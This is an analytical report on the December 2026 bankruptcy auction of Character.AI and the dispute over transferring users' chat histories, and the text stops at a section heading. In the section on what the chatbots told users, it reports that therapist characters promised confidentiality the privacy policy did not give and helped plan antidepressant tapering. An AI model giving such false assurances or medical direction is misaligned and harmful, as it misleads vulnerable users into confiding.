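# The December 2026 bankruptcy auction of Character.AI and the fate of its users' chats

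## The bankruptcy, the auction and the rules for selling customers' data

Character.AI is a chatbot platform on which people talk with invented characters. Its owner, Character Technologies, Inc., filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 and put the platform up for auction on December 1. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in November 2026, won with a bid that Character Technologies values at more than $32 million. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), existing users' accounts, characters and chat histories would move to the buyer with the platform, but accounts and data belonging to users under 18 would not. As of December 6, 2026, the court had not approved the sale and no chats had moved under it. The hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

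### What the company does and what it stores

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Users create characters with distinct personalities and publish them for others to talk to, as Giella explained in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company has barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with the chatbots since 2025, but teenagers used the platform heavily before then, and their accounts still exist.

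Most of what outsiders know about the stored data comes from the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia ("the states"), who objected to the sale in November. By their count, which Giella reported, the sale as proposed at that point included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of which belonged to registered minors. The chats are linked to user profiles, to IP addresses and possibly other location data, and to risk scores that Character.AI assigned to users it had flagged.

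Unlike a shop's customer list, which might show that someone bought a tent, these records hold what people wrote to chatbots they treated as a friend, a therapist or a doctor, including about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Some of the chatbots also encouraged people to confide. When two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, ran tests, a chatbot posing as a therapist told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones noted in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026), an opinion piece arguing for a pause in the sale, that the states presented this exchange to the court. The bankruptcy rule described below depends on the company's privacy policy, not on what a chatbot says, so the exchange is better evidence of what a user might have believed while typing.

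The company has told users about the case, but not individually. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), a blog post from the day of the filing, it said that its privacy policy still protected their information and reminded them that they could delete their accounts or export their data. It then told the court that its about 163 million current and past users were not creditors with a right to notice, and that even emailing them all would be "cost-prohibitive". It proposed to use its blog and links in the app instead, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (2026). Someone who stopped using the app two years ago without deleting their account would probably learn of the sale from the news, if at all.

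The 163 million figure seems inconsistent with others in the same batch of filings, where the company wrote of "tens of millions of users" and consumers numbering "in the millions". The figures may measure different things. The largest covers everyone worldwide who has ever used the platform, while the states' 21 million covers only US accounts.

### Why it failed

Investors valued Character Technologies at $1 billion in 2023, after a $150 million funding round, but its chatbots were expensive to run and brought in little revenue. The company partly blamed its legal bills but told the court that the business would have been unsustainable even without them, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026).

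Character.AI filed for bankruptcy while it could still pay for an orderly sale. It held about $59.4 million in cash, according to the first court motions cited in Rijo's *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million.

The lawsuits concerned harm to children. The best-known case involves Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the site's characters. Other families sued, alleging that the chatbots had pushed teenagers to self-harm and suicide, and the company settled multiple cases in 2026 (Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026).

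Character.AI still faced legal trouble after the settlements. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, had ordered seven chatbot companies, including Character.AI, to describe how they kept children safe. Pennsylvania sued in May 2026 over a bot that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. Pennsylvania and Kentucky are both on the company's list of its 20 largest unsecured creditors. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) also mentioned investigations by US states and foreign regulators.

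The record suggests that high costs kept the company from carrying on alone and that legal exposure deterred potential rescuers, though how much each contributed to the failure is open to argument. From August 2025 a bank approached about 28 possible buyers and investors and received one proposal, which proved unusable. Adam Dunayer, the banker who took over the search, told the court that the others had liked the product and its users, but had said that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great" (Rijo, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, 2026). Dunayer was arguing for a quick auction, so he had reason to stress how thorough the earlier search had been, but he had little to gain from telling future bidders that legal risk had put others off.

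Disney was the exception. It agreed to pay $20 million, mainly for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology, and hired 66 of the company's 86 employees, but it did not want the platform. Rijo found that 18 people remained on the payroll in mid-October, including six on the safety team, and that the company expected only eight to stay through the case. The company had warned in its October post that it would wind the platform down without a usable bid. Anyone hoping to keep Character.AI running therefore had to find a buyer within weeks, before the remaining staff left.

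### How a Section 363 sale works

The company filed under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a business keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells its assets. The company in bankruptcy is called the debtor. Judge Brendan L. Shannon is overseeing the case, No. 26-11603 (BLS), in the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware.

A debtor needs no special permission for everyday transactions such as selling a subscription. It needs the court's approval under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code to sell something outside its ordinary business, such as the whole platform. Such sales attract buyers because the court can usually let them take the assets "free and clear". This means the seller's old debts and the claims against it do not follow the assets, and people with such claims seek payment from the sale money instead. Character Technologies is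 asking for a sale on those terms, to the fullest extent the law allows, according to the court-approved notice it reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

The process starts when the debtor signs an agreement with a stalking horse bidder, whose opening bid sets the minimum price. The debtor often promises this bidder a breakup fee if the assets go to someone else, because the bidder spends time and money valuing assets it may lose to a rival. This case had two stalking horse bidders because two packages were for sale. Disney's agreement covered the licence and certain legal claims. Smirks and Pangs made the opening offer for the platform, including the app, the AI models and the company's accounts with advertising networks, as Rijo described in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026).

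Next, the judge approves the bidding procedures, which are the rules and deadlines for the auction. Shannon did this on November 4. Rijo (2026) reports in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* that he overruled the states' objections to the rules for Disney's bid, but that the timetable changed so that bids were due on November 24 and the auction was set for December 1, and that a clause treating silence as consent was removed.

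At the auction, bidders who have met the deadline can raise their offers. The debtor then picks the offer that is "higher or otherwise better", so it can weigh factors besides price, such as how likely a bidder is to complete the purchase. It also names a backup bidder, who is entitled to buy if the winner's deal falls through. The backup bidder for the platform is Immersive Holdings LLC.

The debtor's choice needs the judge's approval. At the sale hearing, the judge can approve the deal, require changes or reject it. The parties can close the sale only after approval. At closing, the buyer pays and receives the assets.

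General objections to the sale were due on November 18, before the final bids came in, which limits what critics can still raise at the hearing. Under the notice, parties may object after the auction only to how the debtor ran it, to changes in a stalking horse agreement, and to the winner's identity or ability to perform. Objections to the winner's identity or ability to perform are barred if the winner was a stalking horse bidder, as Smirks and Pangs was. Read literally, the notice lets parties who missed the November deadline challenge the auction or the changes to the Smirks and Pangs agreement, but not the choice of Smirks and Pangs as buyer. Objections filed on time are unaffected.

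### Timeline

Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that the states were in court within two days of the filing, before the platform had a bidder. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a digest of press reports, covers the early argument about an independent privacy reviewer. Rijo (2026) gives the signing date for the platform deal in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

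| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 | Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 | *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* |
| October 13 | The court assigned the case to Judge Shannon | Rijo |
| October 13 | Date of Disney's stalking horse agreement | *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* |
| October 14 | A group of attorneys general asked the court to deal with privacy and the protection of minors before any sale of data | Law360 |
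| October 27 | The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman | *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* |
| October 30 | The judge did not require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one | *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* |
| November 4 | The court approved the bidding procedures | *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* |
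| November 13 | The buyer's backers incorporated Smirks and Pangs in Delaware | Dupré |
| November 14 | The company chose it as stalking horse bidder for the platform | Dupré |
| November 16 | Smirks and Pangs signed its agreement | Rijo |
| November 18 | General deadline for objections to the sale | *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* |
| November 20 | The states filed their objection to the platform sale | Jones |
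| November 24 | Deadline for bids | *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* |
| Week of November 23 | The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as stalking horse bidder, on condition that the company reveal who was behind it | Dupré |
| December 1 | Auction date | *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* |
| December 2 | The company announced the winning bids | *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* |
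| December 3–4 | Original dates of the sale hearing | *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* |
| December 7–8 | New dates of the sale hearing | *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* |
| About December 31 | Closing, if the court approves | *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* |

The company announced the new hearing dates on December 2 without explaining why they had moved. The sale is also behind the schedule the company gave in October, when it expected to complete the process by the end of November or perhaps early December. The planned closing date is two weeks after December 17, the closing deadline in Disney's agreement as Rijo reported it in October, so that deal needs an extension unless the parties have already agreed to one.

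### The privacy rule in section 363(b)(1)

In 2005, Congress added a rule about customers' data, Section 363(b)(1), to the Bankruptcy Code. Kyle Miller, a privacy lawyer at Dentons, wrote in *The Increasing Need for Consumer Privacy Ombudsmen* (2025) that the United States had few clear privacy laws at the time, and that the Federal Trade Commission mostly held companies to the promises in their own privacy notices. The rule similarly protects a company's promise, and whether it applies doesn't depend on how sensitive the data are.

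The rule says what a "trustee" may sell, but it applies to Character Technologies because the debtor in a Chapter 11 case normally stays in control and holds the trustee's powers. Applying the rule involves answering four questions in order.

1. Is the debtor selling or leasing property outside the ordinary course of its business? An auction of the entire platform is an easy yes.
2. In offering its product or service, did the debtor give individuals a policy that prohibits the transfer of personally identifiable information to unaffiliated parties, and was that policy in effect on the day the bankruptcy began? Here that day is October 12, 2026. If there was no such policy, the privacy restriction does not apply, and the judge reviews the sale as he would any other.
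3. If there was such a policy, is this particular sale consistent with it? If it is, the debtor may sell the information, and section 363(b)(1) does not require an ombudsman.
4. If the sale is inconsistent with the policy, has the debtor met the extra conditions? These are the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, then notice and a hearing, then the court's approval. Before approving, the judge must consider the facts, circumstances and conditions of the sale, and must find that "no showing was made" that it would violate applicable law outside the Bankruptcy Code.

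A court can approve a transfer that the privacy policy forbids, provided it goes through the steps in question 4. To make the finding about other law, the judge only has to conclude that nobody has shown the sale to be unlawful. In practice, an objector such as a state attorney general has to identify a specific law and explain how the sale would break it.

Many sales never reach question 4. Before the dot-com crash, Miller wrote, companies made blanket statements that they would not sell identifiable data. Now virtually every online privacy notice allows a transfer in a merger, an asset sale or a bankruptcy, so a court can decide that the sale fits the policy and that no ombudsman is needed. Miller thinks this is too quick, because a judge may not be able to tell whether a sale fits the notice without knowing the state privacy laws passed since 2005. He proposes that courts use their general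 powers to appoint an ombudsman for that threshold question, especially when the debtor holds a large volume of data or sensitive data. Character Technologies argued in October that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer, but the court later ordered the appointment of an ombudsman.

Under section 332 of the Code, when a sale needs the hearing described in question 4, the judge must order the US Trustee to appoint one disinterested person as ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman may speak at the hearing and must give the court information to help it assess the sale. That information can cover the debtor's privacy policy, the privacy consumers could lose or gain, the costs and benefits to them, and alternatives that would reduce the harm. The ombudsman may not disclose any personally identifiable information learned in the role. An ombudsman can recommend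 that the judge refuse a sale or attach conditions to it, but cannot block it.

These rules concern "personally identifiable information", which section 101(41A) defines narrowly. The term covers details that an individual gave the debtor to obtain a product or service for personal, family or household use: a name, a home address, an email address, a home telephone number, a Social Security number or a credit card number. The definition also has a second part, which Miller's summary omits. It covers a birth date when connected with one of the listed items, and any other information about an identified person that, if disclosed, would result in someone contacting or identifying that person.

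A conversation about suicidal thoughts is not on the list, so it can meet the definition only through the second part, when it is tied to a name or an email address and its disclosure would identify the writer. Newer privacy laws apply to chats far more readily than the Bankruptcy Code's definition does. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and California's definition is nearly as broad. By March 2025, Miller counted 19 US states with comprehensive privacy laws, most of which have stricter requirements for sensitive categories such as health data and children's data. But section 363(b)(1) makes the judge consider these laws only at question 4, and a sale that passes at question 2 or 3 does not reach that question.

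## The dispute over appointing an independent privacy reviewer

A month before anyone had offered to buy the platform, lawyers were arguing over whether a sale required a consumer privacy ombudsman. Character Technologies told the court that the Bankruptcy Code did not require one because the company's privacy policy already allowed a transfer. The US Trustee and most state attorneys general wanted one. At a hearing on October 30, the judge said he would overrule their objections, but less than three weeks later Lucy L. Thomson was serving as the ombudsman in the case.

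### The attorneys general enter the case

On October 14, two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice of interest (docket 33). Such a notice warns the company and possible buyers of problems they will have to deal with, but does not yet request anything from the judge. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the small news blog Bot Mutiny, pointed out that the filing was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection.

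The attorneys general said they were acting early because the conversations were so sensitive, many minors used the product, some of its features were dangerous, and bankruptcy cases move quickly. The company first proposed a bid deadline of November 20 and a sale hearing on November 24, which left 40 government offices about six weeks to settle on a position.

The attorneys general set nine conditions for any buyer. The conditions described in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) include effective age checks and the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers. A buyer would also have to apply advertising opt-outs to a person's whole account rather than device by device, and could train AI models on chats only as far as users had consented. The filing ran to more than 300 pages with its exhibits, which included Kentucky's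 complaint against the company and a petition from Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine. The attorneys general did not ask for an ombudsman but reserved the right to do so.

In their next filing, on October 23, 31 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposed bidding procedures (docket 66). Under these procedures, a rival would have to offer at least $21.7 million to displace Disney, and Disney would collect a $700,000 breakup fee if it lost. *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney* (Rijo, 2026) reports the states' calculation that a bid as low as $15.2 million could leave more money for creditors than Disney's deal, but the rules would exclude it. Eight more states joined the objection on October 28 and complained that Disney would keep the company's former chief executive and staff even if outbid, according to *Disney keeps Character.ai's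 ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say* (Rijo, 2026). Pennsylvania, one of the company's regulators, also had a direct interest in the price as one of its largest unsecured creditors. These objections had little to do with the chats, which Disney was not buying.

### The Trustee's objection and the company's reply

The demand for an ombudsman came from the US Trustee, who had a later deadline and objected on October 27 (docket 69). Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes the filing as saying that no sale of customer data could go ahead "absent the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman". The Trustee accepted that Disney's bid did not appear to include personal data. But the company was offering nearly everything it owned, including the platform, and it held its users' names, email addresses, phone numbers, birth dates,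 locations, payment information, photos and chats. The Trustee put the number of active monthly users at about 12 million, well below the 20 million or more that the attorneys general had cited two weeks earlier. Users spent an average of two hours a day on the platform.

The legal argument concerned one clause in the version of the privacy policy dated July 1, 2026. Under the heading "Business Transfers", the company reserved the right to "disclose certain information" in connection with the negotiation or closing of a merger, a financing, a "sale of company assets" or an acquisition of all or part of the business. The Trustee called the clause ambiguous because the company had written only that it might "disclose" personally identifiable information, not transfer or sell it. The Trustee also objected to the timing, because the company had updated the policy while it was "actively seeking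 to sell its assets", as Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*.

In the passages that Smalley and Bot Mutiny quote, the Trustee cites no explicit promise in the policy never to sell data. This weakens the Trustee's case, because section 363(b)(1) restricts a sale only if the policy in force on the filing date prohibited the transfer, and a vague permission does not amount to a prohibition. For the restriction to apply, the Trustee needed the court to read the policy as a general commitment to keep users' data from outsiders, with exceptions too unclear to cover this sale.

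The company replied the same day (docket 73), and Disney joined the reply. The company argued that the Code did not require an ombudsman because the policy in force on the filing date permitted the sale and transfer of user data, and that Disney was not buying personally identifiable information. It also told the court that it was short of cash and could not support a much longer process. However, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, the company was willing to consent to an ombudsman "under appropriate circumstances" and was negotiating with the Trustee.

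The company had the better argument about the wording, at least for ordinary account details. The clause's heading includes the word "transfers", and the clause covers the closing of an asset sale as well as the negotiations. A buyer normally keeps the information a seller hands over at closing, so the Trustee's distinction between disclosing and transferring is weak. The phrase "certain information" is a bigger problem for the company, because a user could not tell whether it meant some usage statistics for a bidder to look at or several years of that user's own conversations.

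The company's claim that it could not afford a reviewer is harder to judge. It still had tens of millions of dollars when it filed for bankruptcy, which seems like enough to pay for a few weeks of review. But most of the staff had already gone, so a long delay might have left a buyer with little to take over.

The company also said that it did not share the content of chats for advertising purposes, and that users in the United Kingdom and the European Union could opt out of having their data used to train models. The first statement does not rule out the company using chats for advertising itself, and the opt-out does not cover users in the United States.

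### Earlier versions of the policy

The Trustee wanted the company to put its earlier privacy policies on the record and show whether it had told users in them that their data might be transferred in a sale or reorganization, how it had communicated each change, and whether it had given users enough notice.

One earlier version is available for comparison. The Internet Archive has a copy of the policy dated August 27, 2025, and *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* quotes from its "Business Transfers" clause:

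| Version of the policy | What the company reserved the right to do | In connection with |
|---|---|---|
| August 27, 2025 | It "may disclose certain information" | A merger, a sale of company assets or an acquisition |
| July 1, 2026 | It "may disclose certain information" | Negotiations or closing of a merger, a sale of company assets, a financing or an acquisition of all or part of the business |

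The key words are the same in both versions of the policy, so the company did not first give itself this permission in July 2026. This partly weakens the Trustee's point about timing. But the older version also dates from the search for a buyer or investor, because the company's bank began approaching possible candidates in August 2025. Only a policy from before that month could show whether the company added the clause with a sale in mind.

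The age of the policies matters most for minors. The company stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, so they wrote most of theirs under versions older than the one the company relied on in court. This probably makes no difference under the Code's rule, which depends on the policy in force on October 12, 2026. It could matter under consumer protection law, where an objector might argue that a company cannot apply a new policy to conversations people had under an old one.

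Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that people agree to a privacy policy long before anyone is thinking about a sale, and that this agreement "shouldn't be the only protection for their most private conversations". In her reading, the company had reserved the right to disclose user data in a sale, whatever its users expected. She said a buyer would inherit the old policy but could change its practices if users consented, which some might do in return for an incentive.

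### What the chatbots told users about confidentiality

When users asked the chatbot about their privacy, some of the answers contradicted the policy. The Trustee's objection includes one reply with a promise to share nothing "without your explicit permission" and a description of the chatbot as "a safe, confidential space".

Much of this evidence comes from a small number of tests. The "just between you and me" reply quoted in the attorneys general's notice, the Trustee's objection and a later letter to the judge comes from testing by the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) describes the groups' tests of five therapist characters on the platform. When the tester asked, all five insisted that what the user told them was confidential. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental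 Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026), the company's terms and privacy policy at the time stated that it collected chats and might share data with third parties. Two of the characters eventually supported the user's wish to come off antidepressants and drew up a tapering plan, which gives some idea of the medical detail a chat history can contain.

Five characters is a very small sample for a platform where anyone can make a new one, and both groups campaign for tighter rules on chatbots. Five out of five is still a striking result, though not a very surprising one, because a language model playing a therapist will tend to answer as a therapist would, and therapists keep what their clients tell them confidential.

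The company could fairly respond that a character's lines are fiction, not company policy. That would help it on the question of what the policy prohibited, but less with the review the Trustee had in mind, which was to cover minors' data, health and demographic data, and anything else users "would reasonably expect to be private". A chatbot's statements just before a user confided in it are directly relevant to what that user expected.

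Ben Winters, who co-wrote the report, later sent the judge a four-page letter dated November 12 (docket 176). He warned that data brokers, advertising technology companies and surveillance contractors could abuse the chat logs, and noted that the company also held voice recordings, photos and videos that users had uploaded. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) also describes his argument that the chats are built into the company's AI models, so a sale that excluded the logs might still include the conversations. Winters raised the possibility of "algorithmic disgorgement", in which an authority makes a company delete models it built from improperly obtained data. The letter was not a formal objection and did not ask the court for any specific action.

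### The October 30 hearing

The 39 states and the District of Columbia had previously only reserved their right to an ombudsman, but the day before the hearing they adopted the Trustee's objection in full (docket 80). In two paragraphs of their own, they wrote that an ombudsman was necessary if the company sold anything that might contain users' personal information, and that its sale motion had not made it "readily apparent" that it wanted to sell the whole platform as well as the Disney licence (Rijo, 2026, *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*). The complaint was fair, because Disney was the only bidder the company had named, and in mid-October the company had still not said whether users' conversations were for sale.

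At the hearing, Judge Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections and approve the bidding procedures with some revisions. Rijo based this on the company's own account, which it filed on November 3 with a revised order for the judge to sign. The judge's remarks about an ombudsman are known only secondhand. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* cites a summary by MLex, a legal news service, which reported that he strongly encouraged the company to consider hiring an ombudsman but did not require it to.

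Requiring a privacy ombudsman at that point would arguably have been premature. An ombudsman advises on a sale, but the objections were to the bidding rules, and the only sale agreement then under consideration did not include personal data. The company's revised order rejected the remaining objections to the bidding rules "with prejudice", which stops the objectors from raising them again. Florida, which had joined the objectors separately, continued to oppose the order, while the others accepted its wording.

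The revised calendar also gave an ombudsman more time. The Code requires the appointment at least seven days before the hearing, so with a hearing on November 24, the ombudsman could have been appointed as late as November 17 and might have had only a week to work. Moving the hearing to December 3 moved the appointment deadline to November 26.

### How the court came to order an appointment

A contract template that the company filed on November 5 made an independent review harder to refuse. The 48-page template, meant for buyers of the assets that Disney did not want, contained none of the attorneys general's nine conditions (docket 136). It also excluded investigations and objections by attorneys general from the definition of a "material adverse effect", the contract's test for a serious problem on the seller's side. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's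 user data conditions*, concluded that any protection for users' data would have to come from somewhere else, such as the court's order approving a sale.

On November 14, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder for the app, the models and users' chat content. In October the company had answered the Trustee by pointing out that Disney was not buying personal data, but it could not make that argument about Smirks and Pangs.

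Sometime between the October 30 hearing and November 18, the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), the Oregon Department of Justice's announcement, credits the urging of Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, and the other states, but does not give the court's reasons. The states did press for an ombudsman, but the Trustee had made the formal request, the judge had encouraged the idea, and the company had said it might consent. It seems most likely that the company and the Trustee reached an agreement once there was a bidder for the chats, though the court could also have issued the order over the company's opposition. If the company did agree, the judge may never have decided whether the policy was ambiguous, and the company can still argue at the sale hearing that the policy permits the transfer.

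The US Trustee chose Lucy L. Thomson and filed notice of her appointment on November 18 (docket 182), according to Jones's list of filings. Oregon's announcement that day describes her as a data privacy expert and misspells her name as "Lucy Thompson".

According to Nguyen, the order has Thomson review the sale of accounts, chats and other sensitive user information, as well as the sale of the company's AI assets and the operation of the platform. *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, described the order similarly on November 30. This scope goes well beyond the names, addresses and card numbers at the center of the Code's definition of personally identifiable information. Thomson can advise on a conversation about self-harm without first showing that it fits that definition. She can also review the AI models, where Winters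 thought some of the risk lay.

According to Alaska's announcement, Thomson is also to recommend safeguards before the sale. The state's acting attorney general, Cori Mills, was worried that a future buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors' access to some chatbot features, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Thomson could recommend that the court make those restrictions binding, but she could not enforce them herself. Oregon's description of her as a "court-appointed monitor" could therefore mislead readers, since her job is to advise the judge about the sale and not to supervise the buyer after it.

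### Thomson's report

No report by Thomson appears to be public as of December 6, 2026, so her findings and recommendations are unknown. She can still present any she has to the judge at the hearing.

The deal has kept changing during Thomson's review. When the Trustee appointed her, the proposed sale still included registered minors' accounts. On December 2, five days before the rescheduled hearing, the company announced an auction result and said that no under-18 accounts or data will go to the buyer. It is not known whether Thomson contributed to that change.

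The under-18 exclusion would address part of what the Trustee wanted an ombudsman to examine, if the company can tell which accounts belong to minors. The attorneys general had warned in October that the company might have recorded some children's data as adults'. The sale would still include adults' health information and other confidences. Removing names from the chats might not protect those users. Saubestre told Smalley that several months of detailed conversations can identify a person even when the conversations are supposedly anonymous, and that AI makes it easier to infer sensitive traits from them.

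Her preferred remedy was for users to opt in before their data went to a buyer. That would be difficult in this sale because many of the people whose chats are stored no longer use the app, and few of them would likely answer a request for consent. Most of the old conversations would then be left out of the sale. A buyer who mainly wants a working service with active users might accept that, but one who wants the archive would not.

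## What the 42 attorneys general argued and asked for

An ombudsman can tell the judge how the sale would affect users' privacy, but opponents also needed to show which laws it would break. If the sale conflicts with the company's privacy policy, the judge can approve it only after finding that nobody has shown it would violate other laws. The states tried to show such a violation in an objection to the platform sale (docket 219), filed on November 20, two days after the US Trustee filed notice of Thomson's appointment.

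The attorneys general were responding to the opening offer from Smirks and Pangs of $10 million in cash plus certain liabilities. Since then, the auction has raised the price and the company has announced the under-18 exclusion. But most of their legal arguments do not depend on the price, and several concern adults' chats, so they still matter for the December 7 and 8 hearing.

### Who signed

*Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia. The coalition includes states led by both parties. The nine states not listed are Alabama, Arizona, Iowa, Massachusetts, Montana, Nebraska, New Mexico, Texas and Wyoming.

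The October filings count fewer than 42 attorneys general because two states joined later. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia signed the first notice on October 14. Florida joined that notice separately, according to the company's October 27 reply, and one more state had joined by November.

Jones lists the objection under Friday, November 20, but according to the Illinois announcement, the coalition filed it the following Monday, the day Oregon publicized it. Both dates fall after November 18, the general deadline for objections to the sale. The states had little chance to file earlier because Smirks and Pangs had signed its contract only two days before that deadline. The states had also just objected to the Disney licence in a separate filing, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026).

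### The data at stake

The states put Character.AI's US accounts at more than 21 million and its registered minors at more than 2.1 million. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) also gives these figures, which no court has checked. The account figure probably comes from a lawsuit that the Kentucky Attorney General's Office (2026) filed against the company on January 8. Bot Mutiny reported that the attorneys general, in their October notice, cited Kentucky's complaint for a count of more than 21.6 million US accounts in the company's own records.

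If that is the origin, the count is almost a year old and misses newer accounts. It also covers accounts rather than current users. The figure for minors depends on the age recorded for each account, so a 14-year-old who entered an adult's birth date would count as an adult. Some of the registered minors will also have turned 18 since.

The attorneys general say the archive includes sexual conversations that AI characters drew both children and adults into. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) notes that this is the states' characterization. There is less doubt that the company has long conversations to sell. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), people talk with the same character for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange on its servers.

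The risk scores attached to flagged users' chats raise a separate problem because users did not supply them and may not know they exist. The scores also do not clearly fit the Bankruptcy Code's definition of personally identifiable information, which mostly covers details that people gave the company themselves. A buyer could learn from a score that Character.AI had considered someone a risk without reading any of their chats.

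### The promise not to sell

In October the US Trustee had criticized the privacy policy for being vague about a sale. The states pointed to a more direct statement in the policy, which, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office, told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." A sale for $10 million in cash is plainly for monetary consideration. If the statement covers this kind of deal, it could be the prohibition required for section 363(b)(1)'s protections to apply, and the company could no longer rely on its policy to avoid the extra conditions.

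Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported the states' claim as a promise never to sell, but the quoted sentence describes only what the company does now. The words "for monetary consideration" are also common in privacy notices. California law can treat a swap of data with an advertising partner as a sale even if no cash changes hands, so companies often write that they do not sell data for money, which leaves room for such swaps. Read that way, the sentence is about advertising, not the sale of the business.

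The company's answer is the "Business Transfers" clause it relied on in October. A lawyer for the company would argue that a specific clause about asset sales overrides a general sentence about not selling data. The states can reply that a company whose own policy contains two conflicting statements should not get to choose the one that suits it, especially when the permissive one is so unclear.

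The company's reading is probably still the better one, but the case for it is weaker than it was in October. A lot depends on when the sentence was in the policy, and the Illinois announcement gives no date for it. Under the Bankruptcy Code, only the policy in force on October 12, 2026 counts. If the company had dropped the sentence by then, the states could use it only to argue that the company deceived people who signed up under the older version.

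### State privacy laws and sensitive data

The attorneys general wrote in their objection, "State law bars the Debtor from selling Character.AI users' personal information" (quoted in Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). They argued that this applies particularly to chats that users wrote as minors and chats that contain sensitive data.

This is too broad as a general statement about state law. The California Consumer Privacy Act does not treat a transfer of personal data in a bankruptcy as a "sale" if the buyer takes control of all or part of the business. Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut have similar exceptions. Legislators evidently expected the buyer of a business to receive its customer records.

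But California's exception applies only if the buyer uses the data consistently with the act and notifies people before making changes that materially conflict with what the seller promised when it collected the data. This condition gives the states a better argument than the blanket one. They say that under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honor requests to opt out or delete data, and the deal would not limit how it used the data. A judge could reasonably ask how he can know that the buyer will meet the condition if the contract does not mention it.

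The states overstate this point too if they mean that the buyer would have no duties at all, because a contract cannot override a statute. Californians could still ask the new owner to delete their data, and the owner would have to respect opt-outs they had already given Character.AI. But only some states have comprehensive privacy laws, so users elsewhere would depend much more on the contract or the judge's order.

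The argument about sensitive data is stronger. Most of the state privacy laws require a company to get a person's consent before processing sensitive data such as health information, and disclosure counts as processing. The bankruptcy exceptions are in the definition of a sale, so they do not obviously remove the need for consent. Character Technologies could answer that users consented when they accepted the policy and typed the messages. That consent may cover using the messages to run the chatbot, since the user wanted a reply. It is harder to believe that someone who described an eating disorder to a therapist character agreed to let an investment firm's new subsidiary have the conversation.

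Excluding this material would be hard because it isn't stored in one place, as credit card numbers are in a shop's database. A user might mention antidepressants anywhere in a two-year chat with a pirate character. The company could remove every conversation with a therapist or doctor character, which would be quick but miss a lot, or use software to search the whole archive for sensitive passages, which would take longer and make mistakes. It could also sell the platform without any old chats. This would be the safest option for privacy, but it would upset active users who want their characters to retain past conversations.

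### Children's chats

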